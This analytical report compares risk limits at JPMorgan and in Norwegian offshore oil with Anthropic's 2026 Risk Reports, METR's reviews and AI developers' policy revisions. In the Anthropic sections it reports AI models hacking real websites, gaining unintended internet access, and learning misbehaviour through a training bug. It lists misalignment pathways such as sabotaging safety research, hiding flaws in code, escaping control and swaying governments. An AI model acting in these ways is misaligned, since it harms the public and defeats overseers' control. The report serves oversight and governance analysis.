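JPMorgan's executives saw the old and new estimates compared at least once, in the message of 20 January, but investors got no such comparison. As GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* points out, the bank's filing of 13 April gave first-quarter results without mentioning that the method had changed, and Dimon revealed the change only on 10 May. Treasury & Risk's 2012 article reported that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had said companies are supposed to disclose changes to their VaR models. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, a briefing for the US Congress, also recorded concern that the bank's disclosures had been inadequate.

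Disclosing that a model has changed is only a start, because readers also need to know how much the change moved the estimate. The CIO's reported VaR fell from about $102 million on 18 January to $66 million on 30 January, a drop of 35%. With both estimates available, a reader could divide that change into two parts:

- Under the old model, VaR rose from $102 million to $132 million, a factor of 1.29, as the positions grew.
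- Switching models cut it from $132 million to $66 million, a factor of 0.5.

Multiplying 1.29 by 0.5 gives about 0.65, an overall fall of about 35%. The CIO's measured risk had risen by almost a third under the only method the bank used in both weeks, so the whole fall came from the new model.

An AI developer could publish the same comparison. Suppose its limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year and its usual method puts the risk at 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. A new method puts it at 1 in 20,000 for the same AI models and safeguards. If the developer published only the new estimate, it would appear to have twofold headroom. Publishing both would show readers that only the developer's estimate of the risk had changed, perhaps for good reasons.

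The developer would still need a rule about which estimate counts. A sensible rule would be to use the higher of the old and new methods' estimates for a fixed period, perhaps two quarters, or until an outside assessor has accepted the new method. Under that rule the CIO would have remained in breach throughout February and March. A developer with a better method might have to delay a release because of a worse one, but a ban on changing methods would be more harmful, since AI risk estimates are crude and developers ought to improve them. Some improvements will raise the estimate, for instance when a developer replaces a test that has become too easy for its models.

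When a developer can't rerun the old method, because the test is no longer informative or the experts are no longer available, it can apply the new method to the models it assessed last quarter. Comparing the two estimates for the same models shows the effect of changing the method.

Small revisions need the same treatment as large ones because their effects compound. If a developer revises its method five times and each revision lowers the estimate by 15%, the estimate falls by 56% in total, slightly more than JPMorgan's new model lowered its estimate in one step. The developer should therefore also publish the combined effect of every revision since it first set the limit.

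## Offshore operators in Norway who set their own limits

JPMorgan raised a limit and changed a model to get out of a breach. A company that sets a loose enough limit at the start never has to do either, and Norway's offshore oil industry shows how this can happen. Since 1991, Norwegian rules have required each operator (the company that runs an oil field for its owners) to set its own upper limits on major-accident risk, called acceptance criteria. This requirement is the closest precedent for an AI developer choosing its own tolerance for catastrophe.

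### The rule and the comparison

The numbers go back to 1980, when the Alexander Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized and killed 123 people. According to *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation for the Norwegian regulator, guidelines issued in 1981 called for a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000 for each of nine types of accident, and below 1 in 1,000 for all of them together. Ten years later, the regulator told operators to write their own criteria and to use risk analysis to make sure they met them.

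Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, publishes the current version of the rule with official guidance as *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*. Operators must set criteria for the risk to people on the facility, the loss of main safety functions, acute pollution, and damage to third parties. They then compare the results of their risk analyses with these criteria. Meeting the criteria doesn't excuse an operator from any specific safety requirement in law.

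A typical criterion for people on board is a fatal accident rate below 10, meaning fewer than 10 deaths for every 100 million hours spent there. The regulator itself sets the limit for main safety functions, which are the things that keep people alive in an emergency, such as escape routes and the platform's main structure. The yearly probability of losing one must be below 1 in 10,000.

Abrahamsen and colleagues explain the comparison using risers, the pipes that carry oil and gas up to a platform. An analyst looks up how often similar risers have leaked, then estimates how often a leak would lead to a fire that destroys a main safety function. Suppose each riser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, and 1.5% of leaks lead to such a fire. Each riser then adds 1.5 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. Six risers bring the total to 9 in 100,000, just within the limit, and a seventh raises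 it to 10.5 in 100,000, just over the limit.

The platform with seven risers would need fireproofing and the one with six would not, even though a fire on either platform could cut people off from the lifeboats. Abrahamsen and colleagues object that managers who can't follow the calculation are relying on the analysts' assumptions to make the decision. The managers should be deciding whether to accept that a fire could spread from one riser to the next.

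The evaluation also includes an example with an estimate of 0.6 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000. The limit is about 1.7 times the estimate, but this headroom means little if the analysts know little about the system. They can make pessimistic assumptions to be safe, but then nobody knows how big the margin is. Operators also need looser limits for their designs to pass under those assumptions.

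### Limits that were easy to meet

Vinnem (2021) reports in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* that nearly all operators had set the same limit for production platforms, an average fatal accident rate of 10, and had kept it for more than 20 years. The actual risk fell by almost a factor of ten over that time. The predicted rate, including major accidents, was slightly over 1, so the operators had nearly tenfold headroom.

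People spent about 55.5 million hours on these platforms in 2020, so a rate of 10 would mean five or six deaths a year. (Vinnem equates the limit with one death every two years, but that matches a rate of 1.) The platforms had two fatal accidents from 2001 to 2020.

This headroom came from a real fall in risk, unlike JPMorgan's. But the limit had stopped influencing how operators designed or ran ordinary platforms. Vinnem assumes they kept it high in case they later wanted an unconventional design that protected people less well. An outsider who saw only the headroom would have learned that risk was falling, but not that the limit still allowed it to rise almost tenfold.

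Both reports found that the regulator's own limit on losing main safety functions influenced new designs, while the operators' limits on risk to personnel hardly did. Both kinds of limit applied to the same platforms in the same years, so this is unusually good evidence about who should set them. It isn't conclusive, because the limits cover different risks.

Risk analysis often came too late to change the design. According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, consultants usually analysed the risk while a separate contractor designed the platform. The results then needed approval from the contractor and the operator, and sometimes arrived after the important choices had been made. In those cases, the analysis could only confirm that the design met the criteria. According to the evaluation, this has improved as more design teams have included risk analysts.

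Operators were supposed to keep reducing risk after meeting the limit. But they often looked for further improvements so late in the design that even simple changes had become expensive, so they rejected them. Vinnem describes a gradual shift from continuous improvement to a "good enough" attitude. As early as 2006, a review found some companies using cost-benefit analysis to justify leaving out safety measures that were already accepted practice.

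A strict limit could tempt an operator to do as JPMorgan did. Abrahamsen and colleagues imagine a short but hazardous operation that an operator considers necessary but that far exceeds the limit. They warn that the operator might adjust the risk figures or the criterion.

### Why an operator's limit would be too loose

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, approach the problem through expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. The argument runs roughly as follows:

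1. An operator spends money on safety as long as the spending saves it more than it costs.
2. An accident also harms others, such as people who live on a polluted coast, and the operator doesn't pay for all of that harm.
3. The operator leaves the unpaid part out of its calculation, so it stops spending sooner than society would want.
4. If it sets its own limit, it has no reason to choose one stricter than the risk it already prefers.
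5. Its limit therefore won't generally serve society, and if there is to be a limit, the authorities should set it.

In the invented example below, an accident would cost society $10 billion, of which the operator would bear $4 billion. The last two columns add the yearly cost of safety to the expected yearly loss.

| Yearly chance of accident | Yearly cost of safety | Total cost to operator | Total cost to society |
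|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0 | $4.0m | $10.0m |
| 1 in 2,000 | $1.0m | $3.0m | $6.0m |
| 1 in 5,000 | $2.5m | $3.3m | $4.5m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.5m | $4.9m | $5.5m |

The operator does best at a risk of 1 in 2,000, and society does best at 1 in 5,000. If the operator adopts a limit of 1 in 1,000, it can operate at its preferred risk and report twofold headroom. If the limit were 1 in 5,000, the same platform's risk would be two and a half times the limit.

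The result depends on how much of the loss the operator bears. If its share were more than $5 billion, it would also prefer 1 in 5,000, so heavier legal liability could partly replace a regulator's limit. But liability stops working once the damage exceeds what the company owns, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. An AI-enabled pandemic could easily do that much damage.

Fear of ruin could also narrow the gap. Moving from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 costs this operator a net $0.3 million a year, and a company that a $4 billion loss would destroy might pay that. Such caution is consistent with expected utility theory, but a company that fears its own ruin may still ignore losses that fall on others.

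The weakest assumption is probably that the authorities know which level is best for society and will choose it. Abrahamsen and colleagues concede in the 2020 evaluation that a regulator would also struggle to foresee the effects of a strict limit, and might settle for a weak one. A government that depends on oil revenue also has reasons to be lenient. But the regulator at least has a duty to count everyone's losses. This is close to the Centre for the Governance of AI's view that regulators are the legitimate people to set limits for AI.

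Operators would have a reason to choose loose limits even if they paid for all the damage. According to the evaluation, a strict limit only takes away options, because a company can always add safety measures later. A loose limit would do little harm if the company bore every loss, because its interests would match society's, but AI developers are far from bearing every loss they could cause.

None of this means that Norwegian platforms were dangerous. In *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia*, a talk marking 40 years of the criteria, Haugen (2021) notes that safety improved greatly over the period. Nobody can say how much the criteria contributed, because so many other things changed too.

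### The case for letting operators choose

Before the reforms of the 1980s, several Norwegian authorities wrote detailed safety rules without coordinating them, and some of the rules conflicted. Abrahamsen and colleagues say that this hindered new technology and made safety seem partly the authorities' responsibility. The reforms introduced the principle of internal control, which makes the operator fully responsible for finding and controlling hazards. It seemed to follow that operators should also choose their own limits.

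Operators also know their installations better than a regulator does, and a uniform limit can be unreasonable for an unusual installation. A numerical limit can also help a company's own safety engineers. On some projects, they argued for sturdier designs by warning that a cheaper one might fail the later explosion analysis. However, they were referring to the 1 in 10,000 limit, which the regulator, not the company, had set.

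The argument from operators' knowledge would be stronger if they had used that knowledge to set their limits. Nearly all of them chose the same rate for personnel, even though their platforms and waters differed. Vinnem also expected stricter pollution limits in the Barents Sea, where a large spill could do catastrophic harm and might lead politicians to shut down much of the industry. The industry hadn't proposed any. Vinnem sees no objection in principle to the authorities setting the limits, since Norway's civil protection directorate already does so for the risks it oversees.

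### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

Britain relies less on limits than Norway does. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator that rejects a safety measure has to prove that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The regulator also publishes an upper limit on a worker's average yearly risk of death, either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 depending on whether the installation is new. Operators that meet this limit must still satisfy ALARP. DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017) justifies this approach on the grounds that risks lie on a spectrum and rarely divide neatly into acceptable and unacceptable.

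In the example above, going from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 costs $1.5 million a year and prevents $3 million of expected loss to society, so the operator would have to make that reduction. Going from there to 1 in 10,000 costs $2 million and prevents $1 million of expected loss, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeded three times the benefit, the operator would have to make that reduction too.

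The duty works only if somebody suggests improvements, and a regulator can't easily tell whether a company has looked hard enough for them. Abrahamsen and colleagues add that companies often test proportionality with a standard cost-benefit analysis, which takes little account of uncertainty and removes the bias towards safety that the duty is meant to create.

Norwegian operators have a similar duty, which is stricter in one respect because Norway has no "broadly acceptable" level at which they can stop reducing risk. But Vinnem thinks the British duty is better enforced. British operators must document the measures they considered, including those they rejected, and the courts back the duty more firmly. An AI developer could publish a similar list of rejected safeguards and their costs alongside its headroom.

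Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, proposed managing offshore risk without preset limits, which was closer to the British approach. By 2021 Vinnem opposed abolishing the limits. The earlier proposal had suited an industry of large companies that were willing to pay for safety. Since then, many smaller and more cost-conscious operators had arrived, and the oil price had crashed. Vinnem doubted that a broad duty to improve, which had never had much influence in Norway, would start to work. A duty that depends on goodwill may work just as poorly for AI companies racing one another.

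### The rule today

Norwegian operators still set their own criteria. Section 9 last changed on 1 January 2018 and was still in place in January 2026. Under its guidance, a criterion is an upper limit, and operators must always consider reducing risk further, even when their results are within it. The guidance also calls for operators in the same area to cooperate so that their criteria are comparable.

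The regulator has been considering changes. Abrahamsen and colleagues suggested requiring operators to justify the criteria they choose. Vinnem wanted operators to submit their limits, and the principles for updating them later, for approval with the plan for each new field. He also suggested tying the limits to accident statistics. That would have stopped the limit for personnel from falling so far behind actual safety, although a company that expects a stricter limit each time it improves has less reason to improve.

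Proactima's *Risikoakseptkriterier* (2023), a later report for the regulator, compared four options, ranging from dropping the requirement for criteria to extending it. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, published by Havtil, says this work will inform how Havtil follows up the industry's criteria, but doesn't choose between the options.

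## Anthropic's Risk Reports of 2026

Norwegian oil operators must state a limit on risk, however loose, and compare their risk estimates with it. Anthropic regularly publishes an assessment of how much catastrophic risk its models pose, but it has never published a limit to compare the assessment with, and it rates the risk in words such as "low" and "very low".

The practice began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk from the models deployed that summer to be "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal Anthropic team reviewed the report, as did METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic (2025), both teams saw the passages removed from the public version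 and were asked whether the removals were appropriate. Most of the evidence dated from before 20 August 2025, so the verdict was about ten weeks old when the report was published on 28 October.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its "very low" risk verdict to future models within a specified scope. To do that reliably, a company has to know how much the risk can rise before it is no longer "very low", which is close to having a limit.

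### What the policy requires

Anthropic began requiring itself to publish risk reports in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a report every three to six months, describing the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports, either from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) or from automating research. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, much as an insurer must repeat its self-assessment after a significant change.

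For each threat, Anthropic sets out what its models can do, what safeguards it has, and how much risk remains. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also describe any changes to its safeguards since the last report and any safety goals it missed.

The policy sets no maximum for the remaining risk. It contains capability thresholds and recommendations for the whole industry, such as that a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models won't make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The nearest thing to a limit is therefore the comparison with benefits, which allows more risk whenever Anthropic concludes that the benefits have grown.

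The rules on marginal risk are stricter. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high but still wants to proceed, partly because competitors' models would pose much the same danger anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

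This extra approval is a sensible check, since the marginal argument can justify almost any level of risk if competitors are reckless enough. But the policy doesn't define "high", so Anthropic largely decides when the check applies. It rated every threat low or very low in 2026, so neither report should have needed the approval.

Anthropic has also used "absolute risk" in two senses. In the policy, it means the risk left after Anthropic's own safeguards. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, it means the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The second figure is larger because it counts every developer's risk. Anyone calculating headroom would have to know which sense Anthropic was using.

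The policy requires a full external review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits so much that an outside reader couldn't judge the conclusions. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

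### The ratings in February and August

The February report gives a short verdict on each of four threats. The second report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and describes the company's models as of 15 July. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August ratings below come from his commentary and from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists.

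| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible; revised in August to low | Low |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

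Even the direction of change is open to dispute. The blogger says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", with less conviction than before. Anthropic's February table rates it "very low", but the confusion is understandable because the same report also sums up all four risks as "low". If Anthropic had published 1 in 100,000 in February and 1 in 20,000 in August, it would have been clear that the estimate had risen.

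The misalignment rating has the longest history. After the pilot and the February report, Anthropic published an update in April that rated the risk "Very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers could tell that the risk had risen, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that accompanies the model's release, exists in two versions. The surrounding sentences are the same, but Anthropic writes that its assessment of alignment risk "remains" low in one version and "remains" very low in the other.

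In August Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising the rating to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz traces that summer's breach of the AI company Hugging Face to a series of failures at OpenAI. Those failures prompted Anthropic to review its own records. It found that its models had had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and had hacked real websites in three incidents.

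Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought the evidence probably still supported its "very low" rating, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. This change works like the allowance for overlooked dangers that Benjamin and colleagues recommended after studying the space shuttle. Mowshowitz agrees that an allowance was needed, but would be inclined to call the risk "medium". An allowance expressed in words is hard to evaluate. If a developer instead estimated the risk at 1 in 100,000 and multiplied it by five for possible errors, it could publish both numbers, and readers could debate whether five was the right multiplier.

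### A correction to the February rating

The change to the biological rating had a different cause. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with some of its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The contractors were giving feedback on the models, and their traffic was labeled as internal use. Mowshowitz says roughly 50,000 people were involved.

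Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it published the February report, so that rating relied partly on filters that weren't running. In August it revised the February rating from "very low" to "low", the same as the August rating. Without the correction, readers would have thought the risk had grown since February, when in fact Anthropic had underestimated it in the first report.

The gap may have done no harm, since very few people want to build such weapons. Anthropic worried mainly that a mistake lasting almost a year suggests there are others it hasn't found, and Mowshowitz shares that worry. That is a reason to trust all the filters less, even those that were running properly. If Anthropic had a numerical estimate of the share of dangerous requests that get through, it could have raised that estimate, and readers could have seen how much the headroom shrank.

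Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap themselves. The August report contains several other embarrassing admissions, including that a bug trained an early version of a model to misbehave when it was only supposed to learn to report misbehaviour. Anthropic restarted the training from before the bug. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company didn't have to disclose. A published limit might discourage some of that candour, because each admission would then reduce a figure that investors and politicians were watching.

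### How the August report divides up misalignment risk

Anthropic's August analysis of misalignment comes closest to a quantitative risk model. It defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's models after mitigation. It then lists eight ways the models could cause such harm, including deliberately doing safety research badly, hiding flaws in code or training data to help a future model, escaping the company's control, and undermining decisions in a major government.

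For these eight pathways, it adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment. The first is misalignment it already has reason to think exists. The others are severe forms that it doesn't know about, which could either be pervasive (appearing across a broad range of situations) or depend on a context narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is a product of three factors:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left after mitigation

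Anthropic described these factors in words. The table below follows its claims and adds invented numbers in brackets. In the numerical example, "harm" means the yearly chance of a catastrophe if nobody stopped the misaligned model.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Left after mitigation | Yearly risk (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed (100%) | Low (1 in 10,000) | Likely to be mitigated (10%) | 1 in 100,000 |
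| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (1 in 1,000) | No rating (10%) | Somewhat likely to be mitigated (50%) | 1 in 20,000 |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, rated jointly with harm (1 in 100) | See left (2%) | Likely to be mitigated (10%) | 1 in 50,000 |

The three risks add up to 8 in 100,000 a year, which is 1.25-fold headroom against a limit of 1 in 10,000. Pervasive misalignment accounts for more than 60% of the total even though it is "very unlikely", because it would do so much harm and be hard to contain.

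The result depends heavily on the harm from pervasive misalignment, the one factor that Anthropic did not rate, and changing it would not change any of the words in the table. If this harm were 1% instead of 10%, headroom would rise to about 2.9-fold. If it were 50%, the total would be 2.8 times the limit.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but doesn't help anyone who can't measure the factors. The objection is fair, but SaferAI built its estimates for cyberattacks on a similar identity, and they became useful when experts put ranges on each part. Anthropic could ask its own experts and outsiders to do that here, though the ranges would probably be very wide.

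A more serious problem is that the factors aren't independent. Much of the analysis relies on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at hiding misaligned reasoning and actions. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The chance of pervasive misalignment would then be higher, and so would the share of harm left after mitigation, since staff can't easily correct a problem they haven't detected. Mowshowitz rejects the "somewhat likely to be mitigated" rating for this reason. Multiplying separate best guesses understates the risk when the same mistake would affect several of them, as with the stages of a cyberattack.

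The formula also leaves out deliberately engineered misalignment and harm through any pathway beyond the eight listed. Anthropic argues that its list is sufficient and rates the risk from deliberate engineering as low. Mowshowitz points out that if engineered misalignment is a "low" risk, misalignment as a whole can't be a "very low" one, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The inconsistency would have been obvious if Anthropic had added up numerical estimates.

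### Numbers for new biological weapons

Anthropic did attach probabilities to one threat, the development of new chemical or biological weapons by a well-resourced group. It expects that such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. According to Mowshowitz, it broke the catastrophe into three steps and gave a range for each:

- The chance that a given threat actor attempts to develop such a weapon is 1% to 10%.
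- The chance that an attempt succeeds is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon is 5% to 20% per decade.

Multiplying the lowest values gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as the high end of the overall risk and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Each is ten times the corresponding figure for a single actor, which would be consistent with there being about ten threat actors. Mowshowitz asks how many actors there are supposed to be. The total risk is roughly proportional to that number.

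These figures are precise enough to compare with a limit. The high end is about 1 in 500 a year and the low end about 1 in 200,000. If Anthropic's limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, the high end would be 20 times the limit, the low end would leave 20-fold headroom, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would equal the limit. "Low, with substantial uncertainty" is a reasonable summary of such a range, but it doesn't show that a developer with this limit couldn't tell whether the risk exceeded it.

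Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's figures for attempts and use are too low, especially the 5% to 20% for use, given how often dangerous materials have escaped by accident. Doubling both figures would quadruple the estimated risk. Mowshowitz is also suspicious of any argument that a disaster is unlikely because it needs several unlikely steps. There are only three steps here, and Anthropic thinks the first is probably under way somewhere.

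However, the calculation appears to describe the danger from all such groups, whatever tools they use, so it doesn't give Anthropic's residual risk. Mowshowitz objects that the chance of success ought to depend on how much an AI model helps. To get an estimate it could subtract from a limit, Anthropic would have to work out the chance of success with its models, after safeguards, and compare it with the chance without the models. It already has some of the evidence it needs, including trials that measure how much better people do biological tasks with a model's help.

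### Distance to a threshold for automated research

Anthropic published capability results for automated research, including scores on CoBench, a test in which a model must find the underlying cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Its best internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable overall than the public Mythos 5.

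The gap of about 22 points measures the distance to a level of capability, not the headroom to a risk tolerance. Much of the danger could come before a model reaches that level. A model that did half the researchers' work could speed up AI development considerably, which would leave the company less time to find problems in each new model.

The policy partly allows for this with a second test, which a model can meet without replacing anybody. A model meets it if AI capabilities advance at double their previous rate, making two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The previous rate means both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the work. In the policy's example, computing power and better algorithms together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, so the doubled rate is 81-fold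 (9 × 9) in a year.

In August Anthropic described this doubling as a potential early warning of a greater danger, a combined improvement of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. On the figures in the policy's example, the warning would come when progress was still about a twelfth of the bottom of that range. That gap is a safety margin of a kind, and one of the few in these reports that a reader can calculate, but research that speeds itself up could close it quickly.

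### METR's reviews

In May 2026 METR published a review of the February report's claims about automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". The rating relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

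METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of the model supported that conclusion, as did the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field in the months since its release. Anthropic therefore had a plausible estimate but poor evidence for it. If Anthropic had published a headroom figure in February, it might have been about right, but nobody should have relied on the same method for the next, more capable model.

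METR had a fair amount of private material for these early reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence carried over from its previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic seems to have responded to METR's criticism mainly by revising its reports. METR published two versions of its May review, one of the report as it first received it and one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) had done the same in March, reviewing a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February and then a revised version it received on 3 March. METR recommends that readers of the May review start with the original version. That is good advice for anyone tracking a developer's estimates, because a report that the company has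 quietly improved makes its original assessment of the risk look better than it was.

In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report on much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording after Anthropic's feedback but none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto may make a reviewer write more cautiously, though. Under the policy's rules for a full external review, Anthropic can restrict only the publication of confidential information. METR expected different terms for its future work because Anthropic had announced a new approach to independent evaluators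 after engaging METR for this review.

METR had far more access for its next review, which it published on 5 November. It saw a private version of the August report and extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

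The two findings are compatible, since a capability threshold is not a risk limit. But the disagreement about the threshold matters because, under the policy, a heavily redacted Risk Report would require a full external review if Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed it. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz. METR reviewed two sections of it anyway, but whether the next review is compulsory depends on Anthropic's judgement.

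METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's AI was improving by October. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) puts the central estimate at about twice the pace of a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI itself probably responsible for most of the speed-up. With a threshold of 2, the central estimate leaves no headroom. At the low end of the range, the pace could rise by roughly another 50% before reaching the threshold, and at the high end it is already 50% above it. Anthropic's test uses a somewhat different baseline, so METR's estimate doesn't settle whether the company has crossed the threshold.

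Readers can't check much of the evidence for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one. The agreement let METR say whether its findings depended on redacted material, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's quite uncertain.

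The reviews came long after the reports. METR published its finding about the threshold 83 days after the August report and 113 days after the date that report describes. At that pace, a developer that reported headroom every quarter would receive the outside review of one figure just over a week before the next figure was due.

### What a headroom figure would need

Under the policy's timetable, Anthropic's third report is due by mid-February 2027. To calculate headroom in that report, the company would first have to choose a limit, and it could start from two descriptions of harm it has already published. Its policy defines the new weapons it is concerned about as ones that could cause an event comparable to Covid-19 or worse. In February 2026, it described the sabotage it was most concerned about as raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. Anthropic would only need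 to add a yearly probability to the first description to make it a tolerance. The second is harder to use because Anthropic would also have to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe without the sabotage.

Anthropic would then have to define its ratings numerically. If "low" covered anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year and the limit were 1 in 10,000, a risk rated "low" could have tenfold headroom or be ten times over the limit. If Anthropic kept using verbal ratings, it would at least have to put a boundary between two of them exactly at the limit. A numerical range for each threat would be much better.

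The reports are meant to cover Anthropic's activities as a whole, but risk ratings such as "low" can't be added together. If Anthropic gave the risk from each threat as a numerical range, it could estimate the total.

The August correction to the biological rating is a good model for the line in the form that explains each change. Anthropic would have to give the same kind of explanation for every threat, with numbers showing how much of each change reflects new danger and how much corrects earlier mistakes.

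An outside estimate would also help, because the company would be both choosing the limit and calculating its own distance from it. Confidentiality needn't prevent one. METR has already published a range for the pace of Anthropic's progress while most of the best evidence behind it stayed secret, and it could do the same for the risk.

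## How AI developers have rewritten their own limits

In September 2023 Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels", but it never specified those levels. The commitment still appeared in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company dropped it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

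OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their policies too. All three companies describe acceptable risk in words, so they couldn't raise a number, as JPMorgan did. Instead, they have changed which abilities call for stronger safeguards, which dangers count, and how much their policies depend on what rivals do. Such changes can give a developer more headroom without making its models safer, though the companies had serious reasons for some of them.

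### From a promise to a recommendation

Under version 2.2, each capability threshold came with safeguards meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. If Anthropic then couldn't put the safeguards in place, the policy implied a pause.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has had two lists: the safeguards the company plans to provide whatever its rivals do, and the measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including its filters against biological misuse. It had previously expected to require itself, at a higher threshold, to have security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, but it now only recommends this to the industry.

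The old promise was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of GovAI, traces its exceptions back through earlier versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness threatened an imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception a great deal, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate.

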